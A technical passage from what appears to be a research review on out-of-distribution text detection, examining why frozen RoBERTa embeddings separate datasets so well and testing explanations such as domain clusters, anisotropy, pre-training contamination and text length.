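In the frozen model, the class means of 20 Newsgroups are closer to one another than a typical post is to its own class mean. The twenty topics overlap so much that the dataset forms a single cluster. After fine-tuning, the class means are roughly at right angles to one another.

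The effect of $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score is further evidence for this. Uppaal and colleagues found that detection with fine-tuned models stayed strong until $k$ reached the number of posts in a class, about 400 to 600. Beyond that, the $k$-th neighbour of an ID post lies in another class's cluster, so the distance to it resembles the distance for an OOD text. The frozen model had no such limit, as one would expect if its embeddings do not form separate class clusters.

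A single cluster suits far-OOD detection because the detector only has to tell whether a text falls inside it. It doesn't suit near-OOD detection, because a new class from the same source falls inside it too. Fine-tuning breaks the cluster up because the classification loss pushes the classes apart. The gaps between classes help the detector recognize a new class from the same source, but texts from elsewhere can fall into them. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model imperfectly maps a foreign text to its known classes, which places the text between the classes it most resembles.

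This damage can depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on SST-2. With an added classification head, distance-based detection got worse as training went on, as it had with RoBERTa. Training the model to write out the class name as text largely avoided the decline. The classes still formed clusters, but the paper's plots show the OOD texts staying separate from them.

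But angles alone can't explain the detection scores. Uppaal and colleagues also measured separability, which is how many degrees farther the average OOD text lies from its nearest class mean than the average ID text does. On the NewsCategory split, separability was only 0.138° in the frozen model and 12.2° after one pass of fine-tuning. Yet the frozen model's nearest-neighbour score ordered about 82% of the ID-OOD pairs correctly.

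Separability can also increase while detection gets worse. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE as OOD, separability in the model with ordinary classification training rose from 26.6° after one pass to 29.7° after ten, while its Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.945. The frozen model separated the same pair perfectly. Separability compares two averages, whereas AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap. Groups whose averages are only one degree apart can have no overlap if their texts are tightly packed, while widely scattered texts can overlap even with a gap of thirty degrees.

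### How a small shift becomes a large distance

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose the ID vectors are Gaussian and centred on $(0, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 3 along the horizontal axis and 0.1 along the vertical axis. The OOD vectors have the same spread but are centred on $(0, 0.5)$.

| Text | Position | Euclidean distance from ID mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
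|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID text | $(3, 0)$ | 3.00 | $9/9 + 0 = 1.0$ |
| Another ID text | $(-4, 0.1)$ | 4.00 | $16/9 + 0.01/0.01 \approx 2.8$ |
| OOD text | $(1, 0.5)$ | 1.12 | $1/9 + 0.25/0.01 \approx 25.1$ |

The OOD text looks the most normal of the three by Euclidean distance. Across both groups, Euclidean distance from the ID mean gives an AUROC of about 0.52, because nearly all of that distance comes from the wide horizontal spread the groups share. The Mahalanobis score gives 0.999, because it accounts for the spread in each direction, and the vertical shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations.

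The nearest-neighbour score also works here, although it uses ordinary distances. With 1,000 ID texts in the fit set, an ID text near the centre typically has a neighbour about 0.02 away, while the OOD text in the table is roughly 0.3 away from its closest ID text. Horizontal spread does little harm because the fit set covers the whole width.

Small shifts add up across the 768 directions of RoBERTa-base's vectors. If the directions were independent and Gaussian, an ID text would have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. Shifting the OOD texts by half a standard deviation in every direction would raise their average by $768 \times 0.25 = 192$ and give an AUROC of about 0.999. So a detector can score near-perfectly even if no single feature clearly distinguishes the datasets.

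Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, checked which directions do the work in an image classifier. They used the fact that the squared distance is a sum over the principal components of the ID data:

$$(h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the input lies from the mean along component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID data along that component. Because the score is a sum, they could compute it from only some of the components.

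The network sorted photographs into ten kinds of object, and the OOD images showed house numbers. The nine components with the most variance were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. Accuracy with the other 503 was only 20.5%. But those 503 were better for detecting OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the top nine. The full score had an AUROC of 0.939, and Euclidean distance had 0.893. Most of the useful signal for detection therefore lay in directions that the classifier hardly needed.

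The same mechanism would explain why the Mahalanobis score did so badly within NewsCategory. Its narrow directions correspond to features that HuffPost items share, and an item about sport or weddings has them too. Subject matter varies a lot among the ID items, so it probably lies along wide directions, which the rescaling shrinks. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't shrink them, which may be why it did better.

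Evidence from text is mixed. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 request classes of CLINC150 and split the Mahalanobis distance into components in the same way. The ID requests varied mainly along the first 150 or so components, while the out-of-scope requests stood out on the remaining ones, so Mahalanobis distance detected them much better than Euclidean distance did. But RoBERTa without fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

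That counts against a simple version of the geometric explanation, though not decisively. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests resemble its ID requests in form, and the frozen model tends to struggle with OOD texts of that kind. The decomposition would matter most for a frozen RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups, but neither Podolskiy and colleagues nor Uppaal and colleagues report it for that case. Running it would take little extra compute, since it needs only the vectors that the detector already computes.

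### Does anisotropy explain the difference between models?

Liu and colleagues offer another geometric explanation for why simple cosine distance works so well with LLaMA, which concerns anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions (isotropy), the average cosine similarity between two random vectors would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that word vectors occupy a narrow cone in almost all layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was close to 1.

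Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between whole sentences from CLINC150 was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2.4°) and 0.473 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (about 62°). They conclude that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic and that this lets cosine distance perform very well.

"Isotropic" overstates it, because 0.473 is still far from 0. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, found anisotropy in language models with several training objectives and in transformers trained on other kinds of data, and argue that it may be inherent to the architecture. High average similarity within a single dataset could also mean either that the model squeezes all text into a narrow cone or that the dataset's domain forms a tight cluster. The 1.5° between newsgroup topics is ambiguous for the same reason, since so small an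 angle is unremarkable if all texts lie within a few degrees of each other.

More importantly, the claim doesn't explain the detection results. If a narrow cone made cosine distance ineffective, frozen RoBERTa-large should have done badly with 20 Newsgroups as ID, but in Liu and colleagues' own test it scored 0.998, the same as LLaMA. Only the order of the scores matters, so similarities between 0.998 and 1 can separate two groups as well as similarities between 0.2 and 0.9.

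The Mahalanobis score is even less sensitive to the shape of the space. Suppose one shifts all the vectors by $b$ and stretches them by an invertible matrix $A$, so that $h$ becomes $Ah + b$. The differences from the class means become $A(h-\mu_c)$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A(h-\mu_c) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

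One could spread out RoBERTa's cone of embeddings until their average similarity was close to zero, and every Mahalanobis score would stay the same. Isotropy therefore doesn't explain why this score works in RoBERTa.

The claim has more support when SST-2 is the ID dataset. RoBERTa-large's cosine score was well below LLaMA's there, so the narrow cone may do some harm. But RoBERTa-large's Mahalanobis score was also lower, and stretching the space can't produce that difference. The two models also differ in size, training data and training objective, any of which could contribute.

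Liu and colleagues also attribute a fine-tuned RoBERTa's confusion between questions about bank balances and questions about bills to anisotropy. That seems doubtful, because fine-tuning largely removes it. Podolskiy and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0 between the class means of their fine-tuned RoBERTa.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work by Ait-Saada and Nadif in which making embeddings more isotropic did not necessarily improve clustering. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) reports that several studies have found that vectors which are anisotropic overall can be isotropic within individual clusters. Texts from different domains can therefore be well separated even when all their embeddings lie in a narrow cone.

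### What the domain-cluster explanation predicts

If domain clusters produce the near-perfect scores, the model doesn't need to have seen the test texts. Detection should work just as well on newsgroup posts and reviews written after the model's pre-training ended. It should also get gradually worse as the OOD source becomes more like the ID source. The PEGASUS results fit this prediction, since chat conversations were easy to separate from BBC news and other news articles were much harder.

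A more varied ID dataset should also be harder to separate from OOD data. In the two-dimensional example, a text at 1.0 on the vertical axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100 from the ID mean. Suppose half the ID texts now come from another source, centred at 0.5 on that axis, and the detector fits one mean to both halves. The vertical variance rises from 0.01 to 0.0725, and the same text's squared distance falls to about 7.8. The perfect scores on 20 Newsgroups may be partly due to all its posts coming from one kind of source.

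The explanation does not specify which difference between the datasets the vectors encode. Newsgroup posts and film reviews could lie apart because of their subjects, vocabulary, register, layout or length, and the clusters would look much the same in each case. Memorised text could also form its own cluster. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing one property of the texts while holding the others fixed, and none of the clustering experiments did that.

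## Could the model have seen the test data during pre-training?

A language model can memorise text that appears repeatedly in its pre-training data, and a detector may then score that text differently from similar text the model has never seen. Whether this makes detection look better depends on which texts the model saw (the OOD test texts, the ID texts or both) and on which score the detector uses.

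### Which way overlap pushes the score

In the simplest case, the detector scores each text by its raw likelihood. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so a memorised text gets a higher log-likelihood and looks more in-distribution. Suppose the log-likelihood per token averages −3.0 for ID texts and −3.5 for OOD texts, and varies normally within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If memorisation adds 0.5 to every OOD text, the two distributions coincide and the AUROC falls to 0.50. If it adds 0.5 to every ID text instead, the AUROC rises to 0.92, and if it adds 0.5 to both, the AUROC stays at 0.76.

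The likelihood ratio tends to reverse this, because the pre-trained model's log-likelihood enters with a minus sign. Suppose memorising a text raised its log-likelihood under the pre-trained model by $m$, and the fine-tuned model keeps a share $r$ of that gain. The change in the score is

$$\Delta S_{\text{LR}} = rm - m = -(1-r)\,m$$

If fine-tuning leaves the memory intact, $r = 1$ and the two gains cancel. If it overwrites some of the memory, the memorised text scores lower and looks more OOD. This makes memorised OOD texts easier to detect and memorised ID texts harder to recognise as ID. For example, fine-tuning on newsgroup posts might raise the log-likelihood of an unseen post from −120 to −100, for a score of 20. A memorised post might start at −90 and rise only to −85, for a score of 5. The effect could reverse if fine-tuning on some posts strengthened the model's memory of others.

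Zhang and colleagues use the pre-trained model as a stand-in for OOD data because they assume it estimates the distribution of all human language. On that assumption, having OOD-like text in the pre-training data is part of the method. But if the model memorised the particular test texts, the reported AUROC would be higher than the method would achieve on new texts of the same kind.

For embedding distance, theory does not fix a direction. Let $d = h(x) - \mu$ be the difference between a text's vector and the ID mean, and suppose memorisation moves the vector by $\delta$. With a single class mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

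$$(d+\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(d+\delta) = d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d + 2\,d^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta + \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The middle term can be positive or negative. Along one direction with a variance of 1, an OOD text five units from the mean has a squared distance of 25. Moving it one unit outward raises this to 36, and moving it one unit inward lowers it to 16.

Memorisation could still separate the ID and OOD texts if it shifted all memorised texts in a common direction. If only one group had this shift, the two groups would usually lie farther apart. If both had it, the shift would cancel. Memorisation might instead give each text a more distinctive vector. Memorised ID texts would then spread out, which would make detection worse by increasing the covariance and the distances between neighbours.

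| Texts the model memorised | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD only | AUROC falls | AUROC probably rises or stays the same | Either direction |
| ID only | AUROC rises | AUROC probably falls or stays the same | Either direction |
| Both | Depends on which group gains more | Depends on which group loses more | Either direction; a common shift cancels |

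Frozen RoBERTa's perfect scores are all based on embedding distance, so finding the test texts in its pre-training data would not be enough to show that the scores are too high.

### Experiments with images and 3D objects

A search found no study that measured OOD detection after adding test texts to a language model's pre-training data or removing them from it. The closest experiments use images.

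*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on the ID images and used the maximum softmax probability as the score. Their familiar OOD images came from ImageNet's validation and test data. The networks had seen many similar pictures but not these exact ones, so the experiment concerns familiarity with a kind of image, not memorisation of individual examples.

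Whether familiar images were easier to detect depended on how the network was pre-trained. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, a network pre-trained with class labels scored higher on familiar photographs (0.800) than on low-resolution images from LSUN, a dataset unlike ImageNet (0.741). The same architecture pre-trained without labels, using MoCo v2, scored lower on the familiar photographs (0.492) than on the LSUN images (0.689).

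Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels packs the images of each familiar class into a compact group, and these groups tend to lie outside the regions the classifier assigns to ID classes. Training without labels spreads the same images out, so some land inside those regions. When they dropped the classifier and applied the nearest-neighbour score to the frozen features, MoCo v2's AUROC on the familiar photographs rose from 0.492 to 1.000.

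This is the same kind of detector as the frozen RoBERTa one, so the result suggests that familiar OOD data need not harm it. But part of the score may come from differences in image quality, because CIFAR images are low-resolution and the ImageNet photographs are not. Two other ID datasets mostly avoid this problem. MoCo v2's nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.998 with food photographs as ID and 0.964 with Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects.

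They also tested CLIP, which is trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. With a linear layer trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on the ImageNet photographs was 0.611, compared with 0.958 for a network pre-trained on ImageNet with labels. They attribute the lower score to CLIP having seen most kinds of natural photograph, but the two networks also differ in training objective and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate exposure. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the source of CLIP's training data matters more for OOD detection than the amount, but changing the source alters much besides the overlap with the test data.

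A 2025 survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, lists leakage of OOD information from pre-training as an open problem. It recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs, which CLIP is less likely to have seen. But a lower score on pathology slides would be hard to interpret, because the slides may just be harder to tell apart.

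*OpenPatch* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar 3D objects, comes closer to a controlled test. It repeats the pre-training after removing every class that matches or is related to a class in the ID or OOD data.

| Score | AUROC, original pre-training | AUROC, related classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.573 | 0.621 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.606 | 0.628 |
| Extreme value machine | 0.661 | 0.609 |
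| OpenPatch | 0.720 | 0.671 |

They describe this as a slight overall decrease and attribute most of it to the smaller training set. The two distance scores improved even with less training data, so overlap certainly didn't inflate them here. But all the scores are far below 1.000, and the training examples already had no individual objects in common with the test data, so we can learn little about memorised text from the experiment.

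### What was in RoBERTa's pre-training data?

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists five English pre-training corpora, which total over 160 GB of text. BookCorpus and Wikipedia together supply 16 GB. CC-News supplies 76 GB from 63 million news articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019. OpenWebText supplies 38 GB from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Stories supplies 31 GB from a part of the Common Crawl web archive filtered for story-like text.

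That much is documented, but we can only infer whether the corpora include any of the benchmark's test texts, because the main text of Uppaal and colleagues' paper reports no search for them.

| Dataset | Where its texts come from | Could RoBERTa have seen them? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| NewsCategory | HuffPost headlines and summaries | Likely for some, through CC-News or OpenWebText |
| RTE | Passages from news and Wikipedia, each paired with a short statement | Likely for some passages, less so for the statements |
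| IMDB and SST-2 | Film reviews | Possible, through web pages in OpenWebText or Stories |
| 20 Newsgroups | Usenet posts from the early 1990s | Possible, through web archives of old posts |
| MNLI | Existing sentences, each paired with one written for the dataset | Possible for the existing sentences |
| Multi30K | Captions written for the dataset | Unlikely, unless a crawl included a copy of the dataset |
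| CLINC150 | Requests written for the dataset | Very unlikely |

CLINC150 is the most informative row because its creators published it in late 2019, after the RoBERTa paper appeared in July. RoBERTa is very unlikely to have memorised its requests, yet the frozen model separated them from newsgroup posts with an AUROC of 1.000. A model can therefore get a perfect score without having memorised the OOD texts.

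This doesn't rule out an effect from the ID data. If RoBERTa had memorised many of the newsgroup posts, they might share some feature that CLINC150 requests lack. The test within NewsCategory partly addresses the case where both the ID and OOD data overlap with the pre-training data. RoBERTa probably saw ID and OOD items from HuffPost at similar rates, and detection was poor, so overlap on both sides evidently isn't enough to produce a high score.

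Repetition makes memorisation more plausible. The longest training run in the paper used 500,000 steps, each with 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, for a total of about 2 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, 160 GB of text holds about 40 billion tokens, so the model probably passed over the data around 50 times. The paper describes this run for the large model, and it's an assumption that the base version was trained similarly. Liu, Ott and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting at the end of the run, but a model can generalise well across the data as a whole and still have memorised some passages.

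The same paper reports results on MNLI, RTE and SST-2, which the researchers got by fine-tuning separate copies of RoBERTa. The pre-trained weights don't include that training, so these results don't show that RoBERTa saw the datasets during pre-training. Anyone repeating the OOD test would need to load the pre-trained weights rather than a fine-tuned copy.

### Searching a training corpus

When a corpus is public, researchers can search it directly for the test texts. The usual method is to look for n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens, that appear in both the corpus and a test text. A long match suggests that the corpus contains a copy of the test text.

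Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, show how to search a large corpus for passages that also appear in a test text. For each position in the test text, their index finds the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the corpus. They searched the roughly 300 billion tokens of the Pile used to train the Pythia models and the 8.7 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

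Long matches can also be coincidences, especially stock phrases. They therefore estimated the probability $p$ of each matching sequence with a simple model based on five-word sequences. The chance that it appears at least once in a corpus of $n$ words is about

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

They flagged a match as suspicious if this was below 5%. For a corpus of 10 billion words, that requires $p$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

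OpenWebText is one of RoBERTa's five corpora, so the same kind of index could show how many newsgroup posts and test sentences it contains. CC-News would be harder to approximate but possible, since Liu, Ott and colleagues document the crawl period and the extraction tool. Matches with newsgroup posts need careful interpretation because the posts often quote earlier ones and end with standard signatures. A match on a signature doesn't show that the model saw the rest of the post.

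An n-gram search misses paraphrases and translations. Oh and colleagues considered comparing embeddings instead, but judged it computationally infeasible for corpora of this size. A match shows only that the text was present, and the model may have retained nothing from it. Finding no match is also weak evidence if the search covers only some of the training data. For example, finding no newsgroup posts in OpenWebText would not rule them out in Stories or CC-News.

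### Removing the leak and then adding it back

The surprisal study did more than search for the test data, and its design would work well for OOD detection. Surprisal is the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it, and researchers use it to predict how long people take to read each word. Oddly, larger language models predict reading times less well than smaller ones. One possible explanation was that the larger models had memorised the newspaper articles and stories used in the reading experiments, which would make their surprisal too low.

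Oh and colleagues first measured the overlap between five reading-time datasets and the corpora. Only Provo had passages that appeared in full, most of them fewer than ten times. Matches of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

They then trained models on data without the leak. They divided the Pile training data into 143 chunks, found 18 that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage, and used 10 of them, about 20.9 billion tokens in all. Among models with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, the larger ones still predicted reading times less well on all five datasets, so leakage couldn't be the whole explanation.

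Finally, they deliberately leaked the reading-time texts to the clean models by fine-tuning on them for 5 or 10 steps. This exaggerated the pattern, because the larger models learned more from the same exposure. The suspicion was therefore reasonable, since a serious leak would have biased the results in the direction people feared, but the actual data contained too little leakage to explain the results. However, the retrained models are small, and a model with billions of parameters might memorise a passage after a single exposure.

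A similar experiment on OOD detection could pre-train a small encoder on data with no copies of 20 Newsgroups or the OOD texts, then run the usual detector. If the detector still scored 1.000, that score would not require memorising either the ID or the OOD texts. The experiment could then continue pre-training on the OOD texts only, the ID texts only, or both. The results would fill in the uncertain column of the table of directions.

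A version that needs less compute could start from the released RoBERTa and skip the first training run. But continued training on film reviews would teach the model about film reviews in general as well as about the particular texts. Training on a random half of the reviews and comparing the two halves' detection scores would separate these effects. The halves differ only in exposure, so any consistent difference in their scores comes from having seen the individual texts. If both halves shift equally, the cause is familiarity with the kind of text. Oh and colleagues treat the effect of such late training as an upper bound, because the exposure is recent and repeated.

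### Texts written after the training cutoff

Another way to rule out memorisation is to test on texts written after pre-training ended. For RoBERTa, anything written after July 2019 qualifies. One could keep the 20 Newsgroups fit set and test posts but replace the HuffPost items with ones from 2021. An AUROC near 1.000 would show that the model can detect OOD items without having seen them in pre-training.

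If the score changed, the reason would be less clear. News from 2021 covers different events and uses names that the older items lack. It might also resemble newsgroup posts from the early 1990s even less, which would make it easier to detect and could hide a drop in the score from removing the leak. The new items therefore need a control group of older ones from the same section of HuffPost, matched for topic, length and format.

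Matching can't remove the difference in date itself. A second model can help, ideally one with a later cutoff, so that its training data covers both periods. Suppose RoBERTa scores 0.97 on the old items and 0.93 on the new ones in a moderately hard test. If the second model scores 0.98 and 0.94, its score drops by the same amount even though it could have seen both sets, so the dates or topics are the likely cause. If it scores 0.98 on both, exposure becomes a more plausible explanation. When every AUROC is 1.000, the comparison has to use average detection scores instead, because AUROC stays at 1.000 as long as the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores don't overlap.

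The ID data is harder to replace with new text, because Usenet has changed a great deal since the early 1990s and posts from a present-day forum would be a different ID dataset. New texts can also contain old ones, for example when an article quotes a speech or a website reprints a review. Researchers should therefore search the new set for long matches with older text before claiming that it is clean.

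### Comparing seen and unseen texts from one source

Models with public training data allow a cleaner comparison. The Pile has training and validation splits drawn from the same sources, so an experimenter can compare texts that a Pythia model was trained on with similar texts that it wasn't. A simple test is to fit the distance score on some training texts, use other training texts as ID, and use validation texts from the same source as OOD. An AUROC close to 0.5 would suggest that exposure alone has little effect on the embeddings. The test would still understate the effect for a text that appeared 50 times in the training data.

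When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers can use statistical tests to look for signs that it has seen a benchmark. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, the Kernel Divergence Score, which is especially relevant here because it uses embeddings. It is based on the idea that fine-tuning changes the relationships between the embeddings of unseen texts more than those between the embeddings of texts the model already knows.

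The method embeds all texts in a dataset, fine-tunes the model on them and embeds them again. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the length-one vectors of text $i$ before and after, the similarities between texts $i$ and $j$ are

$$\Phi_{ij} = e^{-\gamma\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}, \qquad \Phi'_{ij} = e^{-\gamma\lVert z_i'-z_j'\rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The contamination score is

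$$S_{\text{KDS}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|$$

and a higher value means that the model has probably seen more of the dataset. With $\gamma = 1$, each term is the change in squared distance multiplied by the original similarity. If fine-tuning moves a pair of texts from a squared distance of 0.5 to 0.9, the term is $e^{-0.5} \times 0.4 \approx 0.24$. If the distance rises only to 0.55, the term is about 0.03. The first pair lowers the score much more, as one would expect for unseen texts.

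To test the score, Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts, raising the share of seen texts from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. On three datasets, the rank correlation between the score and that share was 0.999, 0.997 and 0.975. The average was 0.990, compared with 0.966 for perplexity, a much simpler measure based on how well the model predicts each text.

The seen and unseen texts in those datasets also differ in date, which can make the task easier for reasons unrelated to exposure. The test was therefore repeated on six parts of the Pile, with training texts as seen and validation texts as unseen. The correlation averaged 0.944 and was lowest for Wikipedia, at 0.891. This is better evidence that the score responds to exposure itself.

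In an ablation relevant to distance-based OOD detection, they left out fine-tuning and used only the average similarity between the original embeddings. The correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.683. The frozen embeddings may therefore contain some trace of exposure, but a much weaker one than the change caused by fine-tuning. Even this may be partly an effect of dates, because the ablation used one of the three earlier datasets.

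The score has no threshold above which a dataset counts as seen. The high correlations show only that it rises with the share of seen texts within one dataset. A higher value for 20 Newsgroups than for Multi30K would not necessarily mean more exposure, since posts and captions could respond differently to fine-tuning for many reasons. Comparing newsgroup posts that might have leaked with similar posts known to be absent from the training data would be more informative, if one could find enough of the latter.

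Other tests can miss contamination. One checks whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to a dataset in its published order than in shuffled orders, as it should if it memorised the file. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) applied this test to deliberately contaminated models, some of them trained on translated test sets, and it failed to detect contamination in most of them. The test would also be a poor one for 20 Newsgroups, because a model trained on individual posts from scattered web pages would not have learned the order of the dataset file.

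*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has seen a dataset by placing other examples from the dataset before a text and measuring how the model's confidence in that text changes. The examples usually raise confidence when the dataset is new to the model, but can lower it when the model has memorised the dataset. The method needs no access to the training data and would suit Llama 2 better than RoBERTa, which was built to fill in hidden words. If the test showed that a model had seen the dataset, an experimenter would still have to find out whether that exposure changed the out-of-distribution detection score.

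## Could length, format or style produce the score?

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest evidence that length matters. When they used plain likelihood under the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to separate newsgroup posts from SST-2 sentences, the AUROC was near zero, which means the score ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The ranking was also inverted on five of the other six OOD datasets. The last column shows the AUROC with the sign of the score reversed.

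| OOD dataset | AUROC | AUROC, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Multi30K | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| NewsCategory | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| MNLI | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| RTE | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| IMDB | 0.755 | 0.245 |

The paper attributes the scores to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in datasets such as SST-2 and RTE. It gives no length figures, but the order of the rows fits this explanation. Image captions and requests to an assistant are very short, RTE's passages are longer, and IMDB reviews often run to several paragraphs. Mistral and the larger Llama 2 also gave almost the same AUROCs, which would be expected if the number of tokens largely determines the score.

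A made-up example shows how strong the effect of length can be. Suppose the model predicts newsgroup posts fairly well, with an average log-probability of −2.8 per token, and review sentences badly, at −4.5. A 400-token post then has a log-likelihood of −1,120, while a 25-token sentence has −112.5. The sentence scores much higher even though the model predicts it less well. To score higher than the sentence, the post would need an average above −0.28 per token, or a probability of about 0.75 for each correct token.

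A film review of 350 tokens at −3.2 per token would also score −1,120. When lengths are similar, the order depends on small differences in length and predictability, so an AUROC like the 0.755 on IMDB is unsurprising. The inversion also disappears when all the texts are short. The same score ordered 82% to 96% of pairs correctly on the three collections of requests (ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150).

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this bias but can introduce a smaller one in the opposite direction. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because little comes before them. If the first 20 tokens average −4.5 and later ones −2.8, a 20-token text averages −4.5 and a 400-token text about −2.9. Many software libraries return this average instead of the total, so it is worth checking which one the code uses when repeating the experiment.

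The bias can also make a detector look good. The plain likelihood scored 0.960 on text-message spam, where the likelihood ratio did poorly. The spammers' deliberate misspellings probably helped by lowering the likelihood, but spam messages also tend to be longer than private ones, which would lower it too.

### The likelihood ratio

The score can still depend on length after the pre-trained model's log-likelihood is subtracted, because the difference is a sum over tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.3 in any English text. A newsgroup post of 400 tokens then scores 120 and a sentence of 20 tokens scores 6. The score ranks texts exactly by length, even though the increase has nothing to do with newsgroup content. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would give 0.3 for both texts and lower the AUROC to 0.5.

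Both Llama 2 models also reached 1.000 with the ratio on the IMDB pair, which is evidence against length as the whole explanation. If posts and reviews gained equally per token, a 350-token review would score 105, close to the post's 120, and the two groups would overlap heavily, so the gains must differ. For example, if posts gained 0.3 per token and reviews only 0.02, even a 100-token post would score 30, while a 1,000-token review would score 20.

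However, the IMDB result does not rule out format as an explanation. Newsgroup posts can contain e-mail addresses, subject lines and quoted lines that start with a mark. Fine-tuning could make these patterns much more predictable without teaching the model anything about the posts' subjects. Reporting the ratio per token, with and without these patterns, would separate the effect of format from that of subject.

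The ratio can also rank ID and OOD inputs almost perfectly backwards. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 specialised in law, with legal texts as ID and PIQA's everyday physical tasks as OOD. The model generated an answer to each input. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.992 when computed on the answer alone, but 0.0045 when computed on the same answer given the question. Some difference between the datasets clearly has a strong effect on both scores. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the questions and answers were, so it is hard to say whether length is responsible, but dividing both scores by the number of tokens would be an easy first test.

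### Can length affect embedding distance?

Embedding distance doesn't sum over a text's tokens, so length can affect it only through the text's embedding. This could happen in at least two ways. RoBERTa adds a position vector to every token, and a 256-token text includes positions that a 20-token text doesn't have. The first token's vector also depends on all the other tokens, so it may contain some information about how many there are.

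Averaging is the other route, and Uppaal and colleagues found that averaged vectors worked about as well as first-token vectors. An average over few tokens is noisier than one over many. Suppose the tokens of both datasets have the same mean vector and the same covariance $\Sigma_{\text{tok}}$, and treat them as independent. The average of $T$ tokens then has covariance $\Sigma_{\text{tok}}/T$. If every text in the fit set has 256 tokens, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a text with $T$ tokens is

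$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\left(\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tok}}}{256}\right)^{-1}\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tok}}}{T}\right] = 768 \times \frac{256}{T}$$

That gives 768 for an ID text and about 9,830 for a 20-token text. The standard deviation among ID texts is only about 39, so the detector would separate the two groups perfectly even though their content comes from the same distribution.

Real tokens are not independent. Tokens in the same text share a subject, which creates variation between texts that averaging over more tokens doesn't remove. Suppose this variation is as large as the noise in a 20-token average. The short text's expected distance then falls to about 1,425, still about 17 standard deviations above the ID mean. The effect is probably weaker with real vectors, because their 768 directions are also correlated, but length could plausibly contribute to a score of 1.000.

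This mechanism raises the AUROC only when the OOD texts are shorter than the ID texts. If the fit set contains 20-token texts, a 256-token text has an expected squared distance of $768 \times 20/256 = 60$, far below the 768 of an ID text. The long texts would look more normal than the ID texts, and the AUROC would fall towards 0. Swapping the roles of a long and a short dataset is therefore a useful test.

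Uppaal and colleagues' results partly fit the idea that length plays a role. Their frozen RoBERTa was perfect on the six datasets of shorter texts and slightly worse on IMDB. But IMDB might also be harder because of its style. Ordinary people argue for their opinions in both film reviews and newsgroup posts, so the writing may be more alike.

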